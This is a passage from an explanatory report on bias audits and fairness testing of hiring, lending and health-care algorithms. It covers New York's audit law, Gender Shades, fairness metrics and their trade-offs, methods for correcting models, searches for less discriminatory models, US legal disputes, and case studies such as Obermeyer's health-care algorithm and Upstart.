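The city's approach has changed somewhat since then. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Most of the priorities it describes concern prices and subscriptions, though they include algorithmic decisions. In a speech around the start of October, Levine stressed that enforcing existing laws is the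 core of the city's AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Neither account mentions a penalty under the hiring law. The council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, in *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

### No estimate of the effect on hiring

No published study estimates how New York's law, or any other law requiring bias audits, has changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether New York's law was reducing discrimination, increasing it, or only making it harder to monitor, and later research has not answered the question.

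Comparing the published ratios from year to year is an unsuitable way to measure what audits have changed. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, while others mixed old and new data. Few gave enough detail to show whether the vendor had changed the tool. Some employers posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous one. If employers with poor results stop publishing, the average published ratio will rise even if no tool has improved.

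A better study would compare hiring by similar employers inside and outside the city, before and after July 2023. It would need the employers' own applicant records, including records from employers that decided they were exempt.

There are a few signs of change inside firms. Some of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed said the law had made clients discuss and document their software for the first time. One described clients going from denial to despair at a bad result, and then to acceptance. But auditors also sell advice on what to do next, so they have reason to believe that their audits change firms. The interviews do not show whether selection rates changed for any applicant pool. The employer that stopped using automated tools in New York did not necessarily reduce discrimination either, since its recruiters may be more biased than the software was.

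### Facial-analysis software before and after an audit

The clearest case of disparities shrinking after an audit comes from outside hiring. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results before publishing the paper, which named them.

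In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. They added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The figures are the percentage of people whose sex the software got wrong:

| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
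|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | 0.0 |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. The unaudited companies had higher error rates for this group than any of the three.

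The audit probably caused much of this improvement. The gains were fast and were largest for the group the audit had singled out, and IBM and Microsoft responded publicly to the criticism and described their work on the problem.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, however, because nobody had tested those two in 2017. Their error rates might have been falling just as quickly from a higher starting point, or might always have been worse. There were only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to audit first. The companies could also have prepared for the retest, since they knew which kind of photograph the researchers would use. A model that improved on portraits of politicians may have improved less on badly lit photographs of other people. Amazon disputed the results for its product.

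Even if the audit caused the whole improvement, a similar result would be harder to achieve in hiring. The right answer for each photograph was known, whereas nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have performed. Correcting the errors also lowered the overall error rate by six to eight percentage points at the audited companies, so they didn't have to choose between accuracy and a smaller disparity. *Gender Shades* compared rival products on the same photographs, in public, without needing the companies' consent. A New York audit covers one tool with its own pool of applicants, so a customer choosing between two vendors can't tell whether the one with the higher ratio has a fairer tool or just different applicants.

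### An audit with the vendor's cooperation

Outsiders could test the facial-analysis products because anyone could submit a photograph, but auditing hiring software usually requires the vendor's help. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and colleagues, describes one such audit of pymetrics, the company that screened applicants through games. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on past players whose sex and race it knew, to check that its recommendations met the four-fifths rule for both. With access to the company's source code and data, the auditors examined whether this check worked correctly, whether the models used group membership directly, and whether an employee could bypass the safeguards by accident or on purpose. They concluded that the software did broadly what the company said it did.

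Critics objected to the audit's scope and to the auditors' relationship with Pymetrics. The audit used the four-fifths rule, a standard the company had chosen, and did not test whether the games identified people who would be good at the job. Pymetrics also paid for the work, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there, including its chief executive, Frida Polli.

A narrow audit was reasonable because a broad one was not possible. Outsiders could not have read the source code without permission, and Wilson and colleagues argued that companies need some incentive to submit to audits at all. The audit's result does not conflict with the disparities that the Stanford-led study later found in pymetrics' records, since a check can work as designed on past players and still fail to predict how a particular employer's applicants will score. But the audit confirmed an existing safeguard and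 was not designed to measure whether disparities shrank, so it can't show that auditing made pymetrics' recommendations more equal.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best causal evidence that the design of an audit affects what firms do comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

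Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit. The plants then cut their pollution, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat measurements.

New York's system resembles Gujarat's old one, because the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor and nobody routinely repeats the calculation. Adopting Gujarat's new system would probably make the published ratios more accurate. It might do less for applicants, because Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that exceeded a legal limit on emissions, while New York sets no minimum ratio.

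## Fairness testing and the correction of models

A low impact ratio improves only if someone finds out why it is low, which fairness testing helps to do, and then corrects the procedure.

### How a fairness test differs from an audit

A bias audit usually examines the past decisions of a finished tool, but developers can run fairness tests at any stage. Before training, they can check whether the past decisions in their data favoured one group. While building the model, they can drop a criterion and test again. After release, they can repeat the tests as the mix of applicants changes. If developers learn early that a penalty for career gaps causes a disparity, they can remove the penalty before the tool rejects anyone.

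*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists the usual steps in fairness testing. Engineers state the conditions the software must meet to count as fair, and choose a rule for deciding whether an output meets them. They collect or generate test inputs, run them, check whether the tests were thorough enough to find faults, and repair the software.

The first step, defining a fairness requirement that developers can test, can be difficult. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Developers cannot tell from this what to measure, and a lender that followed it literally could not consider income.

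The inputs also differ from those of ordinary software tests. An engineer can test a calculator with one sum, but cannot judge a model's fairness from one applicant's score of 0.6. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) explains that testers usually need either a pair of inputs to compare or a set of people from different groups.

### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose a firm tests a hiring model on 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and already knows who does the job well. The share of a group that does the job well is its base rate. Here it is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. (A gap like this might come from unequal training, from an advertisement that attracted different kinds of applicant, or from a biased measure of good work.)

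| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable people the model selects | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable people | 50 | 80 |
| Unsuitable people the model selects | 10 | 16 |
| Everyone the model selects | 50 | 32 |

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, Y is 1 for a suitable person and 0 for an unsuitable one, and Ŷ is 1 if the model selects the person. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the model selects someone from group A.

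**Equal selection rates**, or demographic parity, requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The model selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a ratio of 0.64, so it fails.

**Equal error rates**, or equalised odds, requires the model to treat suitable people from both groups alike, and unsuitable people alike:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The model selects 80% of the suitable people in each group (40 of 50 and 16 of 20) and 20% of the unsuitable people in each group (10 of 50 and 16 of 80), so it satisfies equalised odds. Equal opportunity, a weaker version of this test, requires equal selection rates only among suitable people.

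**Calibration** requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. If S is the score,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Suppose 50 people from each of two groups score 0.6. The model is calibrated at that score if 30 from each group turn out to be suitable. If 30 from group A but 40 from group B are suitable, the score underrates group B. The health-care algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for illness failed in a similar way, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

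Predictive parity is the nearest equivalent of calibration for yes-or-no decisions. It requires selected people from each group to be equally likely to prove suitable. The model in the table fails this test because 80% of those selected from group A are suitable (40 of 50), compared with 50% of those from group B (16 of 32).

### Why a model cannot satisfy every measure

A perfect model would select all 50 suitable people from group A, all 20 from group B, and nobody else. But its selection rates would be 50% and 20%, a ratio of 0.4. The imperfect model in the table has a better ratio only because it wrongly selects more people from group B.

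To equalise the selection rates, the firm would have to make some mistakes. If it selected 35 people from each group, it would turn away 15 suitable people from group A and take 15 unsuitable people from group B. Any other common rate between 20% and 50% also produces 30 mistakes among the 200 people, so accuracy cannot exceed 85%.

Equal error rates and predictive parity also conflict. For a group with base rate p, let TPR be the share of suitable people the model selects, FPR the share of unsuitable people it selects, and PPV the share of selected people who are suitable. These quantities are linked by

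FPR = TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV × p / (1 − p)

If the true positive rate (TPR) and positive predictive value (PPV) are the same in both groups but the proportion of suitable people (p) differs, the false positive rate (FPR) must also differ, unless the model never selects an unsuitable person. Suppose the firm still selects 16 of the 20 suitable people in group B, but requires 80% of those it selects from that group to be suitable, as in group A. It can then select only 4 of the 80 unsuitable people in group B, or 5%, compared with 20% in group A.

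Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues published versions of an impossibility result in 2016 and 2017. When groups have different base rates and a model makes mistakes, its scores cannot both mean the same thing and produce the same error rates in every group.

The result explains a well-known dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. As Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) recount in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, journalists found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The software's supporters replied that a given score corresponded to about the same risk for both groups. Both sides had their numbers right but disagreed about which kind of equality a court should want.

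Better engineering does not remove this choice, so an organisation has to decide which measure matters most for its decision. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) describes equal opportunity as giving all creditworthy applicants the same chance of a loan. This measure suits a lender mainly worried about turning away people who would have repaid. Calibration suits someone who acts on the score itself, such as a doctor deciding whom to examine first. On its own, though, calibration is a weak protection. A model that gave everyone in group B a score of 0.2 would be calibrated, since 20% of them are suitable, but might never select any of them.

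The choice of fairness measure also depends on what the organisation can observe. Lenders and employers never learn how the people they rejected would have done, so they can estimate predictive parity from their own records, but not the share of all suitable applicants they selected. This is one reason why fairness tests in hiring mostly compare selection rates.

Error rates and calibration are also reliable tests of fairness only if the outcome the model predicts is measured fairly. If supervisors' ratings define who is "suitable" and the supervisors are prejudiced, a model can do well on both tests by reproducing their prejudice.

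### Changing one detail and comparing the results

A perturbation test changes one attribute in an input and checks whether the output changes. Researchers also call it a counterfactual test. Correspondence studies use the same idea. If f(x, a) is the decision on application x with attribute a (1 for selection, 0 for rejection), the average effect of changing the attribute from b to a over n applications is

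(1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ, a) − f(xᵢ, b)]

Suppose a firm submits 200 applications to its model twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The decision changes for 30 of them. In 24 cases only the group A name gets an interview, and in 6 only the group B name does. The average effect is (24 − 6) / 200, or nine percentage points in favour of group A. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some changes may be random. But if all 30 were random, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur only about once in 700 tests.

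This test isolates the effect of the name because nothing else changes. It also needs no data on which groups real applicants belong to or who would do the job well.

Counterfactual testing misses anything that the tester leaves unchanged. The invented scoring model that penalises career gaps would give identical results under any name, and its impact ratio would still be 0.67. A tester could also find the penalty by adding or removing a career gap, but this would not show whether the penalty was justified. It is also unclear what a man's CV would have looked like if he had been a woman, because her school, hobbies and employment history might all have been different. Some researchers use a causal model of how sex affects each of these, but the result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

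### Correcting the data before training

Developers can correct a model by changing the data before training, by changing the training itself, or by adjusting the results afterwards. (Researchers call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.)

One method for the first stage is reweighing, which changes how much each past record counts. Consider again the recruiters who disliked group B, and whose decisions taught a model to penalise career gaps that they themselves had ignored. Reweighing takes four steps:

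1. Count the people in each combination of group and outcome.
2. Calculate how many there would have been if group had made no difference. The recruiters interviewed 26% of all applicants, which would be 156 people from group A and 104 from group B.
3. Divide this expected number by the actual number to get a weight.
4. Train the model with each record counting in proportion to its weight.

| | Actual | Expected | Weight |
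|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, interviewed | 180 | 156 | 0.87 |
| Group A, rejected | 420 | 444 | 1.06 |
| Group B, interviewed | 80 | 104 | 1.30 |
| Group B, rejected | 320 | 296 | 0.93 |

In the weighted records, 26% of people with career gaps and 26% of those without got an interview, so the data give the model no basis for penalising gaps.

Reweighing works this well only because prejudice against the group caused the whole disparity. The result would be different if the recruiters had ignored group membership and disliked gaps, interviewing 35% of people without a gap and 10% of people with one. The weights would be the same, but the penalty for a gap would shrink only from 25 percentage points to about 22. If the firm interviewed people at the rates the model predicted, the impact ratio would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70.

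Another method changes the past decisions themselves. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a popular version called "massaging", in which software relabels borderline cases. Samad and colleagues point out that corrections to the data work with any type of model, but relabelling can be subjective.

A developer can also change what a model predicts. Researchers who studied the health-care algorithm trained a version to predict chronic illness instead of spending. The new version predicted about as well, with a much smaller racial disparity.

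### Correcting the model during training

Training software adjusts a model in many small steps to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. A developer can add a penalty for disparity, so that the software minimises

loss + λ × (gap between the groups' selection rates)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap. The software selects the model with the lowest total of loss plus λ times the gap. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.500 and a gap of 0.10, and another has a loss of 0.505 and a gap of 0.04. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 0.505 and 0.507, so the software selects the first model. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.510 and 0.509, so it selects the second.

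The developer first chooses which gap between groups to penalise, such as a gap in error rates. They then train a model at each of several values of λ, the weight on the penalty, measure each model's accuracy and disparity on people whose records were not used in training, and pick one. A related method sets a limit, such as a gap of at most 0.02, and finds the most accurate model within it. Another, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's output, and adjusts the first model until those predictions become poor.

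These methods need group labels during training, but the finished model can score new applicants without them. If the penalty is large, the model might close the gap by rewarding any trait that is more common in group B, whether or not it matters for the job. This would help only the members of group B who have the trait. A firm that buys a finished model cannot use these methods because it does not control the training.

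### Adjusting decisions after training

A firm can leave the model alone and change how it uses the scores. Suppose it selects everyone who scores at least 0.60, and this threshold picks out 40 of the 50 suitable people in group A (80%) but only 12 of the 20 in group B (60%). To achieve equal opportunity, the firm:

1. scores a set of people whose suitability it already knows;
2. calculates, for each group, the share of suitable people above each possible threshold;
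3. chooses thresholds that make the shares equal, for example 0.60 for group A and 0.50 for group B, if 16 of the 20 suitable people in group B score at least 0.50;
4. looks up each new applicant's group and applies the matching threshold.

Lowering the threshold for group B also lets through more unsuitable people from that group. To equalise both error rates, the software may have to change some decisions at random, which means two people from the same group with the same score can get different decisions.

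This kind of correction is inexpensive and works on a purchased model whose workings are secret. But it requires the firm to know each applicant's group when it decides, and to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Title VII forbids this different treatment in US employment tests.

### Which corrections appear in public code

Das and colleagues found 204 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, that used at least one of 13 software libraries for measuring or correcting bias. About 71% were tutorials or exercises, and the other 60 dealt with practical problems such as credit approval.

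Among the practical projects that corrected a model, 44.8% did so during training, 37.9% before it and 17.2% after it. Research shows the same order. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues reviewed, 212 covered corrections during training, 123 before and 56 after, with some publications counted more than once.

The projects' measurements were more basic. Five-sixths of the 60 projects relied on general figures such as the number of false positives, and one-sixth used a ready-made measure for comparing groups. None used the libraries to check whether similar individuals got similar treatment, or to look for disparities within a group. Only a minority of the projects corrected anything. However, public code is weak evidence of what happens inside companies, which rarely publish theirs. Lenders, for example, mostly compare alternative models.

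### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Many different models can be equally accurate at the same task, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. One model approves all three men who would repay but only one of the three women. Another approves two of the three in each group. Both models make two mistakes in ten decisions, so they are 80% accurate, but the first approves 60% of men and 20% of women, while the second approves 40% of each.

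A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second model and may never find it. To search for a less discriminatory alternative, the developer builds many models with different criteria, settings or types of algorithm, and measures the accuracy and disparity of each. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, point out that developers already try many versions to find the most accurate one, so measuring disparity at the same time adds little work. Samad and colleagues, most of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil-rights group, suggest first comparing different types of algorithm, which they consider takes fewer resources than tuning a single type exhaustively.

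The developer then has to decide how much accuracy to give up. A common measure of accuracy for scoring models is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen suitable person a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a firm's search produces these invented models:

| Model | AUC | Loss of AUC against the baseline | Impact ratio |
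|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.780 | – | 0.67 |
| Model 1 | 0.778 | 0.3% | 0.74 |
| Model 2 | 0.773 | 0.9% | 0.83 |
| Model 3 | 0.750 | 3.8% | 0.91 |

The tolerance is the largest loss the firm will accept. If it picks the model with the highest impact ratio within its tolerance, the results are:

| Tolerance | Lowest acceptable AUC | Choice | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.780 | Baseline | 0.67 |
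| 1% | 0.772 | Model 2 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.741 | Model 3 | 0.91 |

A firm with zero tolerance could truthfully report that it had searched and found no acceptable alternative, although the same search with a tolerance of 1% takes it above the four-fifths threshold.

Zero tolerance also treats the AUC as more precise than it is. If the firm tested the baseline on 1,000 suitable and 1,000 unsuitable people, the margin of error on 0.780 would be about 0.02 either way. Comparing two models on the same people gives a smaller margin of error, but a difference of 0.002 could still easily be due to chance.

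Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, disagreed with an independent monitor over when an alternative model is accurate enough to replace the original. Upstart had agreed to let the monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants and searched for alternatives by changing the model's inputs and settings. It treated a model as an adequate substitute if its performance fell within the range of statistical uncertainty around the original's, and it found several. Upstart replied that the approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The work took almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

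American law does not specify how much less effective an alternative may be than the model or policy it would replace. Black, Koepke and colleagues describe how some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". The federal housing department rejected the stricter wording. Regulators have also accepted alternatives that would have cost car-loan companies some interest revenue.

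### Alternatives that only look better

A model can do well on existing data and badly on new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) demonstrate this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* with an absurd rule. The rule memorises the people in the firm's training data who proved suitable and selects only them from that data, but it selects everyone in the records of actual applicants. It is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless. Complex models can do the same thing in ways that are harder to notice.

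Developers guard against this by keeping back some data and measuring the model on them only after training. But a developer who tries hundreds of models on the same reserved data will find some that look fair by chance, and needs data on new people to check the chosen model. Courts have a harder problem, because whoever proposes an alternative model may already have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts can't rely on measured figures alone and have to judge whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to keep its advantage in future. A simple model is usually more likely to do so than a complex one.

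Laufer and colleagues also show that finding an alternative with less disparity and no loss of performance is, in the worst case, so hard that no known method can do it efficiently for every problem. Searching can still help, though firms might cite this result as a reason not to. In experiments on real data, Laufer and colleagues generated alternatives at random and sometimes reduced the disparity on new data without reducing performance. A firm can improve on its current model without finding the best possible one. The gain may be smaller if the current model is already very accurate, because an alternative works by distributing mistakes differently, and an accurate model makes few.

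Black, Koepke and colleagues want the law to require firms to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model. Firms have the data, the skills and the trial models, and a rejected applicant usually has none of them. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law-review article, would leave the burden with plaintiffs, who have more reason to look hard, if they can get the testing data. The two proposals are compatible, because Black, Koepke and colleagues would still let a plaintiff produce an alternative that the firm had missed.

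### Whether correction is itself discrimination

Every correction that targets a gap between groups requires information about group membership. Critics argue that such corrections are disparate treatment, because the firm changes its decisions based on race or sex. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020), by the legal scholar Jason Bent, raises this question using the example of an employer that gives its model applicants' race to offset the disparity that a model without this information would produce.

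The US government made a broader version of the argument in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI challenging a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. In a passage quoted by the law firm Proskauer, it reasoned that a developer can prevent unequal outcomes only by using race, sex and religion when building the model. Colorado replaced the law within three weeks. The compliance date for the new law is 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

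Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, writing for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, accepted that correction treats people differently by race but defended it as lawful affirmative action. They compared it with government contracting, where courts had allowed some preferences to remedy specific past discrimination. Under their proposal, developers would estimate the effect of past discrimination and correct the model by the same amount. Ho and Xiang acknowledged that the legal doctrine was unstable, and the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions has made their argument harder to win.

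The other reply is that many corrections are not discrimination. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a California Law Review article that predates the 2023 ruling, argues that the law forbids treating individuals worse because of race but does not forbid awareness of race. If a developer discovers that supervisors underrated Black employees who were just as productive as others, and removes those ratings from the training data, White applicants may lose an advantage, but they had no right to it. There is also no single correct model of what each applicant deserved, since many models perform equally well and select different people.

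On this view, the legal risk depends on how and when the developer uses group data:

| Correction | Likely legal position, according to *Race-Aware Algorithms* |
|---|---|
| Repairing or adding training data | Lawful |
| Choosing a less biased target | Lawful |
| Removing a criterion that the developer judges to be unjustified | Should be lawful |
| Automatically adjusting the model until the disparity disappears | Uncertain |
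| Using different cut-offs or adjusted scores to equalise results | Probably unlawful |

The most common methods in public code correct the model during training, and most of these fall in the uncertain row. Black, Koepke and colleagues also concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. They argue that choosing between finished models is different, because no decision about an individual depends on that person's race. They add that the 2023 ruling concerned the Constitution's equal protection clause, which does not directly bind private companies.

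A firm that picks Model 2 over its baseline does so because of the effect on different groups, and an applicant whom the baseline would have selected could complain about that motive. The Office of Legal Counsel's view of neutral changes made for racial reasons would support such a complaint. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, in the Virginia Law Review, finds that Supreme Court decisions conflict on whether public bodies may deliberately use neutral means to achieve racial diversity.

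The timing of a correction may matter as much as the motive for it. In *Ricci*, New Haven threw out the results of an exam that firefighters had already taken. The Supreme Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A firm that compares models before using any of them is closer to designing a test than to discarding its results. Its legal position is stronger still if it can give a job-related reason for its choice, for example that the criterion it dropped did not predict good work.

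In lending, federal regulators have reduced the legal pressure to look for alternatives. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm briefing, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. The rules had included it since 1977. Lenders can still search for alternatives. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicts that states or consumer groups will challenge the change in court, and notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict rules.

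## Evidence on whether testing and correction reduce disparities

Correction methods often shrink measured gaps between groups in tests, but it is harder to establish whether they also do so in decisions about real people. Most of the evidence comes from benchmark datasets, which are public collections of past records that researchers reuse to compare methods. In a few cases, researchers have used a company's own data to recalculate what its model would have done. Measurements from corrected systems in use are even rarer.

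### Comparisons on benchmark datasets

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight correction methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health-care needs. They used four types of model and repeated every test 20 times, with a new random split of training and test data each time. In 32 tasks, the methods were used to narrow the gap on a single characteristic, such as sex. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and fell significantly in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell significantly in 52% and rose significantly in 7%.

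These are the average results for the three most widely used methods, one from each stage at which a developer can intervene:

| | Advantaged group selected | Disadvantaged group selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.9% | 34.8% | 0.71 |
| Reweighing the records before training | 44.6% | 38.5% | 0.86 |
| Adversarial debiasing during training | 46.2% | 35.4% | 0.77 |
| Equalising error rates after training | 46.5% | 39.2% | 0.84 |

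The ratios are calculated from the averages, so they are only a rough guide to any one task. Adversarial debiasing, probably the most elaborate of the three methods, reduced disparities the least, and in 4 of the 32 tasks it lowered the disadvantaged group's selection rate.

A higher selection rate does not always mean better decisions. When Chen and colleagues equalised error rates after training, the model selected 2.5 percentage points more of the suitable people in the disadvantaged group, but 5.7 points more of the unsuitable ones. Selection may harm unsuitable people. For example, a borrower who cannot repay ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record.

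Corrections also tend to make models less accurate. In a 2023 comparison of 17 methods by some of the same researchers, cited in *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025), the methods significantly reduced the models' performance in 53% of cases and improved fairness in 46%. Both got worse in a quarter of cases. Fairness improved in 24% to 59% of cases depending on how it was measured, so a developer could make the same method look good or bad by choosing the measure.

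Earlier research on images and text found that corrections often equalise results by making them worse for everyone, known as levelling down. On the tabular data that Chen and colleagues used, the disadvantaged group gained while the advantaged group lost. They then applied the best recent method only to the disadvantaged group. This kept the gains without harming the other group, and the overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied it to everyone.

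That result depends on benchmarks not limiting how many people a model can select. An employer with 260 interviews to offer cannot add a candidate without dropping another. The method also treats people differently by group when the decision is made, which would be hard to defend under Title VII.

*Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) reports that no correction method worked best across three standard datasets, and that a method's performance can depend on which measure of bias the developer wants to reduce. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods on seven datasets for models that analyse images. Ordinary training without correction did about as well as the specialised methods, and sometimes better. Training on randomly altered images, a standard technique not designed to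 reduce bias, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that, on tabular records, conventional bias corrections consistently beat methods that try to get fair predictions from a language model through the prompt's wording and choice of examples.

The benchmarks behind the averages above are weak. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) cites research showing that three of the most popular datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, are not appropriate for comparing correction methods. Those three supply 24 of the 32 tasks. The task in Adult is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, which is not a decision anyone makes about an applicant. Hort and colleagues also warn that results on public data might not transfer to real applications.

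Benchmark studies rarely compare models with people either. *How is fairness measured in practice?* (Putman, Lewis and Rudoler) reviewed 312 studies of prediction algorithms on real-world data, published between 2015 and early 2025. Of these, 88% compared one algorithm with another, and only eight studies compared an algorithm with human decisions. An employer that raises its model's ratio from 0.71 to 0.86 has improved the model, but does not know whether the recruiters it replaced had a ratio of 0.6 or 0.95.

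### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

The best-known correction on real company data concerns the health-care algorithm that excluded race but used spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals used this commercial product to choose patients for a programme that provided dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health records from a large academic hospital to compare 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

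The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. To estimate how many Black patients had missed out, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

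The algorithm predicted costs well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some of them to get care, and that discrimination or a lack of trust in doctors may have contributed. Because the algorithm scored patients by predicted cost, its scores understated how ill Black patients were.

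The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. None of them used race. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicts | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for | Share of all active chronic conditions that the top 3% account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
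| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it ranked highest. The model became better at finding ill patients but worse at finding expensive ones. Whether that counts as a loss of accuracy depends on what the programme is for.

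The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

The 84% figure was recalculated from past records and describes how the new score would have ranked patients. The company had not yet put that score into use, though Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvement in a later version. Their original analysis was independent, but the 84% came from work with the manufacturer, using its data.

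### The lender that disagreed with its monitor

Outsiders tested Upstart's lending model while it was in commercial use. After complaints that the company's use of education data might penalise graduates of historically Black colleges, Upstart agreed to the monitoring in December 2020 with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group. The law firm Relman Colfax led the work, and *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of its four public reports.

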